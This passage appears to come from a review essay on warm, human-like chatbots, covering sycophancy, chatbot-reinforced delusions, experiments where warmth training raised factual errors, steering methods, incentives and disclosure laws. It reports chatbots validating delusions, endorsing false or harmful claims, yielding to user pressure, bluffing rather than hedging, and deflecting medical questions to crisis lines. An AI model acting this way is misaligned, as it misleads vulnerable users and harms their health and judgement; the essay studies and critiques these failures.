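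The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence about trust. The researchers recruited 120 people, but the degrees of freedom in their main analyses (2 and 99) imply that they analysed only about 102, or roughly 34 in each group. Disclosure accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in belief change (*r* = 0.382). This correlation differed significantly from the one in the expert group (*p* = .045), but not from the one in the web page group (*p* ≈ .09 on the same test). The paper also reports a model in which four measures of the relationship explain 82.5 per cent of the variation, but the model's figures match a regression without an intercept. Such a regression compares predictions with zero instead of with the average, which can make a modest fit look excellent.

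Someone whose belief changes a lot may still end up with an inaccurate one. A participant whose belief in the false claim fell from 7 to 4 changed more than one whose belief fell from 3 to 1, but still believed the claim more strongly. In all three groups, people who initially believed the claim more strongly changed more.

Sen and Lee's experiment also cannot show that closeness led people to believe the false claim. Everyone had the same small talk with Drew before hearing it, and the groups liked Drew about equally, with average ratings above 6 out of 7. Testing this would require a group that heard the claim without any small talk. If closeness made the claim more believable and its correction more effective, the two effects might cancel out when a chatbot corrected itself, but many errors outside experiments are never corrected.

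### Feedback loops and delusional beliefs

Some researchers worry most about long relationships in which neither side corrects the other. Dohnány and colleagues propose that a chatbot and a user can strengthen each other's errors, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. For example, a user might write that their colleagues seem to be plotting against them. The chatbot, which tends to agree with users, treats the suspicion as reasonable. The user becomes more convinced and writes with more certainty. The chatbot's next reply is based partly on those messages, so it is likely to go further. The same loop can strengthen the user's belief that the chatbot understands them, while they spend less time with people who might disagree.

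Repeated agreement from a chatbot can mislead. Suppose a user suspects a plot at their office and puts the odds that it is real at 1 to 4. If a friend who works there independently came to suspect a plot, this might reasonably double the odds. But if the chatbot would agree whether or not there was a plot, the odds should stay at 1 to 4. A user who treats five such conversations as agreement from five independent friends doubles the odds each time and reaches 8 to 1. Closeness could make this mistake more likely, because agreement from someone who knows the user well seems to count for more. Osler describes a similar danger in an account of people building false stories with a chatbot.

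Dohnány and colleagues tested part of the idea with 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation shows that the loop can occur between two language models, but it had no human participants. The researchers also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the results do not show how often an ordinary chatbot would. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human-like makes people more open to letting it change their beliefs.

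Two clinicians who co-wrote the paper had seen patterns resembling the loop in British mental health clinics, in people with mania or emerging psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often involving delusions). *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Excerpts from his conversations suggest that a chatbot had reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice. This is better evidence than a news report, because the doctors could see what the chatbot wrote. But a substance had induced the episode, so the case is not evidence that the chatbot caused it, though the chatbot may have made the delusions firmer or treatment harder.

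*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* mentions another published case of psychosis that first appeared around a period of immersive chatbot use, and describes the evidence on psychiatric outcomes as limited but growing. Much of the literature is still theoretical. Six of the seven articles on "AI psychosis" covered by *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* were conceptual. In the seventh, Yeung and colleagues tested chatbots with simulated users whose messages became increasingly delusional. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and were especially likely to do so when the user only hinted at them. This is worrying in close relationships with chatbots, where a hint of a delusion may look like ordinary confiding.

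Later explanations largely agree with Dohnány and colleagues about the mechanism. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and factual errors, but call this provisional. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, draw on media accounts, court documents and a compilation of cases, and also describe a feedback loop. They treat AI-induced psychosis as a working idea, not an established diagnosis. The agreement between these papers adds little evidence, since they rely on much the same theories and on cases that attracted attention because they went badly.

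Case reports also leave the order of events uncertain. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep little and talk for hours, and a chatbot is available all night. Long, intimate conversations in the weeks before a diagnosis could therefore be an early symptom of the illness, a contributing cause or both.

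## How training for warmth changes accuracy, and what follows for users

Experiments on how people respond to a warm chatbot usually set its answers in advance, so only the wording differs. But companies make chatbots warmer through training or instructions, and either method may also change how often the chatbot is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by retraining five models to be warmer, then asking the original and warm versions the same questions.

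### How the researchers made the models warmer

The researchers began with a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. They sampled equally from several types of request, including ones that ChatGPT had refused, because leaving out refusals might have taught the models to stop refusing harmful requests. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in the 1,617 sampled conversations without changing their meaning, and checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals.

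The researchers fine-tuned five models from 2024, continuing the models' training on this small set of conversations. The models were Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. To measure warmth, they used an older model, GPT-2, to compare how probable a reply was after phrases such as "My friend said" versus "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the conversations and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found the retrained models' replies warmer.

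The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and other disinformation (Disinfo) and medicine (MedQA). The researchers reworded the medical exam questions to sound like a user's, so that "A 15-year-old boy presents with" became "My brother, a 15-year-old". GPT-4o marked the models' open-ended answers, and people checked a sample of its marking.

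### How much accuracy fell

The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. Allowing for differences between tests and models, the average rise was 7.43 points. In relative terms, errors rose by about 60 per cent on average, with the largest increases on tests where the originals made few mistakes.

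The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* compares two models' answers when asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The version trained for warmth replied, "Many believe that Adolf Hitler did indeed escape from Berlin in 1945", and mentioned declassified American documents that supposedly supported the idea.

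Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence to each question. The sentence expressed an emotion, described the user's relationship with the chatbot, said how much was at stake or stated a wrong answer that the user believed. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
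| How much was at stake | 7.42 |
| Relationship with the chatbot | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several separate analyses, so small differences between them mean little. Sadness and wrong beliefs widened the gap most clearly. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness did not change it significantly, so a user who told a warm model that they felt close to it would not have received much worse answers as a result. A user who expressed both sadness and a wrong belief, for example by saying that they were grieving for their father and had heard that coughing helps, would be in the worst position.

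The paper's abstract reports that warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 points higher, which is more than most of these figures. The paper does not show where that range comes from. It probably describes particular models under particular conditions, since in the paper's charts some of Qwen's accuracy losses exceed 20 points while GPT-4o's stay below 10. The average of 7.43 points is a better guide to how much warmth training raised the error rate on ordinary questions.

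### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the warm models had become less capable in general. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and on a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Most of the models had therefore probably kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

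The warm models' answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors. But each 100 characters made a difference of only 0.32 points, so the 143-character difference accounts for about half a point. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found a rise of 6.99 points.

The most important control was "cold" fine-tuning. The researchers took the same conversations, had the replies rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style, and trained three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were consistently lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was significant in 79 per cent of comparisons. This suggests that the warm style, rather than the content of the conversations, made the warm models less accurate.

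This control has two weaknesses. A cold style may improve accuracy by encouraging a model to state facts bluntly, which could hide some of the accuracy lost through fine-tuning. For GPT-4o, the researchers also had to train the cold version more gently than the warm one because its training was unstable, so the two versions are less comparable than those of the other models.

Finally, they instructed three models to be warm without fine-tuning them. Accuracy often fell again, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. The largest, 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama, occurred when users stated wrong beliefs. The effect therefore does not depend entirely on fine-tuning.

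### Whether the warm style had agreement built into it

The researchers made models warmer partly by training them to use "validating language". A critic could object that a model trained to validate users will naturally agree with them, so the researchers partly assumed what they set out to show.

The instruction to preserve meaning only partly addresses the problem, because a rewritten reply can keep every fact and still begin "That's such a thoughtful way to look at it". A model trained on thousands of such openings might learn to begin by expressing approval of whatever the user has said, and then make the rest of its reply consistent with that approval.

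The objection is strongest for questions that state a wrong belief, where the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher. It is weaker for questions that don't state one, because a model has less to validate, and the warm models' error rate was still 7.43 points higher on those. Some of these questions suggest a false answer, as the one about Hitler does, but ordinary trivia questions usually don't, and the error rate on TriviaQA rose by 4.9 points. Built-in agreement is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it may explain much of the increase in sycophancy.

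To settle this, researchers could train one model to express sympathy without approving of anything the user says, and another to approve without expressing sympathy. The distinction may matter less to users of existing products, since a company that trains a chatbot to be friendly may well train it to validate them too.

### A control with no change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) challenge the original experiment most directly, in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that it needed a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three small models on the unedited replies, on warm rewrites, or on rewrites whose tone varied with the subject.

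Averaging their results for the three models gives the following falls in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test | Trained on unedited replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| MedQA | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Training on the unedited replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a mismatch between the long, varied conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

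However, their experiment could have missed an effect of warmth. Two of these three tests were multiple choice, a format on which Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also did well. On TriviaQA, where models wrote their own answers, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen lost four points more than the versions trained on unedited replies. The warm version of the third model, a small DeepSeek-R1, lost nine points less, which cancels out the other two models' extra losses in the average.

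The models' size may also matter. All three had about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment only the model of that size lost general knowledge. Fine-tuning itself may therefore explain much of the damage to small models. For larger models, the cold control remains fairly good evidence that warmth was responsible, but nobody has yet tested large models, free-text answers and training that leaves tone unchanged together.

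Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples from the same datasets as many of the tests. Accuracy mostly held up even when every reply was warm, and Llama's score on TruthfulQA did not change. This shows that warmth training need not reduce accuracy on factual questions, although this training had in effect prepared the models for those tests.

In that experiment, warm training still made all three models less honest on one test, MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Llama's score fell from 50 to 27 per cent. Versions trained to be warm only with users who needed emotional support, and direct, firm or professional otherwise, scored higher than the uniformly warm versions every time.

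Their results on emotional users are also mixed. When they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, models became more honest on MASK but usually did worse at medical reasoning. The original Llama's score on the medical test fell from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. Such a referral would not help a user who needs to know what to do about chest pain, though it might seem caring.

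### Agreement in models from 2026

The closest evidence on current chatbots comes from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), which tested how they behave under social pressure, without any retraining. A language model played a user who pressed each chatbot over five messages to accept an unjustified view. In one conversation, a user anxious about a performance review tried to justify manipulating test data. Another language model judged whether the chatbot had given in or flattered the user, and whether it had ignored or distorted the user's feelings.

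Under an ordinary prompt, the eight models failed on sycophancy in 26 to 64 per cent of the relevant conversations. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured versions on which one of the eight, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed. About a third of the failures were severe. Nearly all the failures came after the chatbot's first reply, so a test that stops after one answer would miss most of them.

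Seven of the eight models rarely came across as cold. The exception, Grok 4.6, was also the least sycophantic. Pulipaka and colleagues changed the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts) to see whether they could reduce one fault without increasing the other. The table shows the percentage of conversations that two of the models failed.

| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
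|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| Be accurate and acknowledge feelings | 24.9 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 0.9 or less |

The prompt that asked only for accuracy nearly eliminated sycophancy but made both models colder. The prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy by more than half without making them colder. The researchers wrote the combined prompt to do well under their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result shows that current models can often stay accurate while acknowledging how someone feels, if their instructions ask for both.

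The experiment doesn't show whether warmth training would make these models less accurate, as it did the models from 2024. The newer models make fewer factual mistakes without it, but their tendency to give in under pressure suggests that the underlying problem remains.

### Separating warmth from agreement inside a model

If warmth and sycophancy share part of their representation inside a model, training for one could bring the other with it. Researchers can look for this with steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. They average the activations for examples that show a trait, subtract the average for examples that do not, and add a multiple of the difference:

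new activation = old activation + *α* × (average with the trait − average without it)

A positive *α* should strengthen the trait, and a negative one should weaken it.

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, away from sycophancy. Its sycophancy score fell from 85 to 46 per cent, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5 per cent. The directions for the two traits overlap, so steering away from one also steers away from the other.

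Adding warmth back in the usual way raised warmth only to 30 per cent. When the researchers first transformed the activations so that each trait had its own independent axis, warmth recovered to 42 or 43 per cent, with sycophancy at 51.5 per cent in both cases. Warmth was still well below its original level, so the method separated the traits only partly. Steering towards warmth alone did not increase sycophancy, but this is weak evidence because the model was already so sycophantic.

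*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports a cleaner separation between related behaviours. In three models, steering could increase agreement with false claims without affecting praise or agreement with true claims, and could change praise separately. This gives some hope that chatbots can be made warmer without becoming less accurate, although the experiment did not test warmth.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers could reward warmth and accuracy together, or train models on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. A warm reply about coughing could then be, "I'm so sorry about your dad. Coughing won't help, so please call an ambulance if you ever have chest pain like his."

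### How agreement affects people's judgement

A chatbot's agreement can affect users even when no fact is in dispute. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often 11 models approved of what users had done and how this approval changed people's views of their own conflicts.

One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The rates for general advice and harmful actions exclude replies that neither approved nor disapproved.

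Cheng and colleagues summarise this by saying that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase over zero cannot be calculated. On general advice, people approved 39 per cent of the time, so a difference of 48 points would put the models at about 87 per cent.

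A chatbot can approve of what a user has done without sounding warm. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship. Participants rated agreeable and critical models as equally objective, perhaps partly because of academic language like this.

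In three experiments, 2,405 people received either approval or disapproval. Some imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum, and others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In the live conversations, approval raised people's sense of being in the right by 1.04 points on a scale from 1 to 7 and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.49 points. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

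The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than approval making them more certain.

One experiment, with 804 participants, also varied whether the chatbot's tone was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or whether they would make amends, but the chatbot's agreement with them affected both. If warmth training makes a model agree more, it could still distort users' judgement through the content of its replies.

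### Why companies may favour agreeable chatbots

Participants liked the chatbots that misled them. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and trusted the model's ability and integrity 6 to 9 per cent more. They were also 13 per cent more inclined to return to it for similar questions. The study collected these answers after a single session and did not track whether participants came back.

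Some users say they would accept mistakes in exchange for a more human-like tool. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) surveyed 173 Americans, 113 who used both ChatGPT and Google daily and 60 who used only Google daily. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement that they would prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like "despite incorrect or misleading information". Those who used both daily averaged 3.52, between neutral and agreement, while those who used only Google daily averaged 2.72.

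This is a weak measure of what people would sacrifice. The statement left out how many errors there would be and what they would concern, and someone might agree with it just because they prefer ChatGPT. Human-likeness also didn't stand out, since daily users of both gave almost the same answers about conversation (3.48) as about ease of use (3.54). Yazan and colleagues show that some regular users are prepared to say that accuracy is not their only concern, but not that these users would accept false advice about a heart attack.

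Companies still have a reason to make chatbots agreeable. Users can tell at once whether a reply is friendly and takes their side, but they may never discover that it was wrong. Training a model on immediate ratings therefore rewards approval of the user more consistently than accuracy. Cheng and colleagues add that this approval encourages people to adopt a chatbot and keep using it, so developers have little commercial reason to make chatbots less approving.

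Other pressures favour accuracy. The University of Oxford notes that, after public concern, companies including OpenAI have withdrawn changes that made chatbots more agreeable. Some companies, such as Anthropic, also train their models to be honest. The incentive to be accurate is probably strongest where customers can check the results, as programmers can by running code. It is weaker where users may never discover a mistake, such as when a chatbot tells someone they were right to stop speaking to their sister.

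A company that ran only standard tests of ability could also make its chatbot less accurate while believing it had changed only the tone. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did nearly as well as the originals on two such tests. The full loss of accuracy appeared only on free-text questions, especially those with emotions and wrong beliefs added.

### The two effects combined

Suppose warmth training raises a chatbot's error rate from 20 to 27.4 per cent, close to the average rise Ibrahim and colleagues measured. Suppose also that warm wording raises users' agreement with wrong answers from 35 to 53 per cent, the approximate rates implied by *The Decision to Verify*. Multiplying the error rate by the agreement rate gives the share of questions on which users accept a wrong answer.

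| Chatbot | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Agreement with wrong answers | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20 | 35% | 7.0 |
| Less accurate, same agreement | 27.4 | 35% | 9.6 |
| Same accuracy, more agreement | 20 | 53% | 10.6 |
| Less accurate, more agreement | 27.4 | 53% | 14.5 |

The number of false answers that users accept roughly doubles, from about 7 to about 15 per 100 questions. The loss of accuracy alone would raise it to about 10, and users' higher rate of agreement alone would raise it to about 11. The combined rise is larger than the sum of these two rises because users also accept the additional wrong answers at the higher rate.

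Users would also accept more of the warm chatbot's right answers, at 85 per cent instead of 75, but it would give fewer right answers. They would accept about 62 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 60 before. More than seven of the roughly nine extra answers they accepted would be false.

The rise in errors comes from a study of retrained 2024 models answering in free text, while the agreement rates come from a study in which people answered deliberately difficult multiple-choice questions with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Both inputs are uncertain. If Shi and colleagues are right that fine-tuning rather than warmth causes most of the errors, a company could avoid those errors with better training data, and the total would stay near 11. If the effect on agreement were due to chance, the total would be about 10.

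A more accurate chatbot would mislead people less often in either case. An error rate of 5 per cent, for example, might rise to 8 per cent if training for warmth increased errors by about 60 per cent, as it did in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests. With the same agreement rates, users would then accept about four false answers per 100 questions instead of about two.

Sad users could fare worse. Adding the 11.9 points that Ibrahim and colleagues found for sadness to the original 20 per cent gives about 32 wrong answers in every 100, of which users would accept about 17. Users can probably avoid some of these errors by leaving their feelings and their own guess at the answer out of factual questions. Someone asking about heart attacks should still mention that their father died of one, because family history matters medically, but they don't need to add that they have heard coughing helps.

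## Notices, reminders and checking tools

A company could attach several kinds of notice to the reply that recommends coughing through a heart attack, each correcting a different judgement. It could say that no human wrote the reply, that chatbots make mistakes, that no research supports the claim about coughing, or that "I'm so sorry about your dad" is no sign that the advice is sound. Lawmakers have concentrated on telling users that a chatbot is not human, but only the notice about the research would give the user a direct reason to reject the advice.

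### What a useful remedy has to do

A remedy should lower users' acceptance of false claims more than their acceptance of true ones. Someone who ignores everything a chatbot writes won't follow false advice to cough during a heart attack, but will also ignore a correct instruction to call an ambulance.

Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and users accept 80 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. A warning that makes people more suspicious of everything might lower both rates by 10 percentage points. Users would reject nine more right answers and only one more wrong answer. If links to sources lowered the rates to 78 and 30 per cent instead, users would reject about two more of each. In signal detection theory, the warning mainly changes *c*, users' readiness to agree, while the links raise *d*′, their ability to tell right answers from wrong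 ones. General warnings do more harm as chatbots become more accurate, because there are more right answers to reject.

Researchers can apply this test only if they show people both right and wrong answers. Liao and Sundar's study of a checking button does not meet this condition because their health assistant gave only false information.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's text, available in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), requires a notice that a companion chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, when operators know a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that they are dealing with AI and,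 at least every three hours of continuing use, remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the law would have required reminders for users of any age at the start of every interaction and every three hours after that. Under the final law, an adult who knows they are talking to a companion chatbot may never see a notice, even if they use it every evening.

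In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies must design chatbots so that people learn they are interacting with AI at the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July, but the only Article 50 duty it postponed was marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it. This delay applied only to systems already on the market, whose providers had until 2 December 2026.

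In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) interprets the exception for obvious cases narrowly and does not accept a vague word such as "assistant" as a notice. It expects one prominent notice to be enough in most cases, but says periodic reminders are likely to be needed in riskier ones, including health advice and AI companions that users may become attached to. It also warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see too often.

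China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa) came into force on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service or question-answering tools that do neither. Providers must tell users that they are interacting with AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must display a conspicuous reminder, such as a pop-up, that AI generated the content. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must also remind users to keep track of their usage time.

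According to Scientific American's *China’s Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone*, China's draft rules would have required services to tell people they were using AI at login and again every two hours. The final text requires only a reminder about time every two hours.

The European rule rests most explicitly on the assumption that people who know they are talking to a machine will judge its claims better. According to the Commission's guidelines, the rule is meant to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust in what a system produces.

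### Whether an AI label changes what people believe

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing that AI wrote a message changes how persuasive it is. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. They told some participants that AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and showed the rest no label. The messages changed people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far their views moved or how accurate they thought the message was.

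In the experiment on conspiracy theories, conversations with an AI also reduced belief whether it was labelled as an AI or as a human expert. An AI label can even increase acceptance. In Colombatto and Fleming's experiment with striped patterns, participants changed their answers more often when they thought the contradicting advice came from an algorithm.

Labels affect how supported people feel. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written responses to their emotional experiences. Participants rated the responses as more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as written by a human. The difference came mainly from responses that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. A label might therefore make a message such as "I hate to think of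 you going through that alone" less comforting without changing whether the user believes the chatbot's factual claims.

None of these results is surprising if the judgements about a chatbot are separate. A user may believe the label and still accept the advice for several reasons:

- They already knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the label told them nothing new.
- They think of machines as knowledgeable, so learning that a machine wrote the advice gives them no reason to doubt it.
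- The reply contains what looks like evidence, and they are judging that rather than the speaker.
- They respond to a friendly manner automatically, whatever they believe about its source.

A more basic limit is that the same label appears on every reply, true or false, so users cannot use it to decide which ones to reject. At best, it could make people examine the content more closely. Chen and colleagues' video presenting language models as machines seemed to have this effect, but it did not help people identify wrong answers.

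The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues and the nine studies of empathy show that labels can fail to reduce persuasion and can reduce felt support. None of them compared acceptance of true and false claims, so they cannot show whether labels make users more discerning.

### Whether repeated reminders could harm attached users

The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that compulsory reminders that a chatbot is not human could harm some of the people they are meant to protect. Many users of companion chatbots already know this, and some confide in the chatbot because a machine will not judge them or gossip. For someone who is isolated and feels supported only by a chatbot, a reminder may draw attention to the absence of a person and make them feel more alone.

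This objection applies most strongly to China's pop-ups, because providers must show them to users who seem dependent, and these are likely to be the users a reminder would hurt most. Timing also matters. A grieving user who has just written about their father's death might take the message "this is an AI" as a rejection, but would probably barely notice it at the start of the conversation.

A defender of reminders can reply that people can know something without keeping it in mind. Bhat and Long's idea of emotional truth depends on the user continuing to recognise that the system does not feel, and hours of intimate conversation could weaken that recognition. Children and people who are losing touch with reality may never have had a firm grasp of it. For these users, a reminder could be worth the brief distress it causes. Companies could also reduce the distress by wording the reminder kindly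 and suggesting a person to call.

An experiment could test both sides' predictions. Researchers could randomly assign regular users of a companion service to see no reminders, one at the start of each session, or one every few hours. They could then track users' loneliness, contact with other people and chatbot use for some weeks. They would need to report results for the most attached users separately, because an average could hide harm to a small group.

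There is less reason to expect reminders to protect users against false claims than against dependence. If people who believe a label still find a message just as persuasive, repeating the label every three hours is unlikely to make the message less persuasive. California's reminder to take a break might help more if it led a young user to ask somebody else.

### Factuality indicators

A notice that a reply may be wrong is more relevant to the judgement that matters for safety. A general warning, the simplest version, seems to have little effect. The warning icon on Liao and Sundar's health assistant barely affected trust, and most people in the study by Luettgau and colleagues reported following GPT-4o's advice despite being told to treat it with caution.

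In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested more specific notices, which they call factuality indicators. In June 2025, each of 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly looked at a screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer. The question was about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half the versions contained a wrong answer, including one that recommended starting labetalol at 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100.

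The researchers compared six designs:

- no indicator;
- a label under the answer that gave the chatbot's confidence as high or low;
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble;
- a percentage, either 85 or 30;
- icons of sources;
- icons of sources with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach".

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. Trust was highest with the confidence label, followed by the source icons and then the percentage. The label and the icons each beat the percentage by only about 0.15 standard deviations. Ratings were often no higher or lower with an indicator than without one. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between designs disappeared.

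The participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a right answer would be higher than one of a wrong answer about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if participants were guessing. Participants were warier of medical answers, but they were not significantly better at spotting the wrong dose.

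Indicators of high confidence raised accuracy ratings from 3.62 to 3.77, almost exactly as much as the answer being correct did. Because the effect was about the same for right and wrong answers, low confidence made people doubt both, and the indicators were not a useful remedy.

However, the experiment's design made this result likely. Warren and colleagues paired high and low confidence with right and wrong answers equally often, so the indicators carried no information about which answers were right. They could have helped only by prompting people to examine the answers more closely. A real indicator would be useful if it showed low confidence more often on wrong answers. If it showed low confidence on every wrong answer, and the two effects added together, the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers would roughly double to 0.3 points. That is still small on a five-point scale,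 though participants had no decision to make and little reason to pay attention.

Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, their trust fell by 1.42 points on average if it was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should prefer cautious indicators, because overconfidence in a wrong answer damages trust more than excessive doubt about a right one. Cautious indicators protect the chatbot's reputation, but overly cautious ones could also lead people to ignore good advice.

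People also interpret confidence indicators differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some of whom took "85 per cent" as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". A high score would therefore discourage this user from checking the answer, even though the indicator should encourage checking.

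### Chatbots that express uncertainty

A chatbot can also state its doubts in the reply itself. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions. Some answered alone, and others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, some of which were wrong. When the search engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. A further analysis suggested that people's accuracy improved because they accepted fewer of the wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

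This study measured responses to both right and wrong answers, and its result is among the more encouraging for any remedy, but the analysis of wrong answers was exploratory and needs repeating. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The more human-sounding "I'm not sure" may therefore have protected people better, perhaps because it clearly applies to the answer that follows, while "it's not clear" could describe the state of medical knowledge.

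Expressing uncertainty helps users only if a chatbot does it more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and hedges on 8 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. A hedged answer then has a 40 per cent chance of being right, and an unhedged one has a 90 per cent chance. If the chatbot hedged on everything, each answer would still have an 80 per cent chance of being right, and users would soon learn to ignore the hedges. Kalai and colleagues point out that most models that bluff on standard tests also have a reason not to hedge at all.

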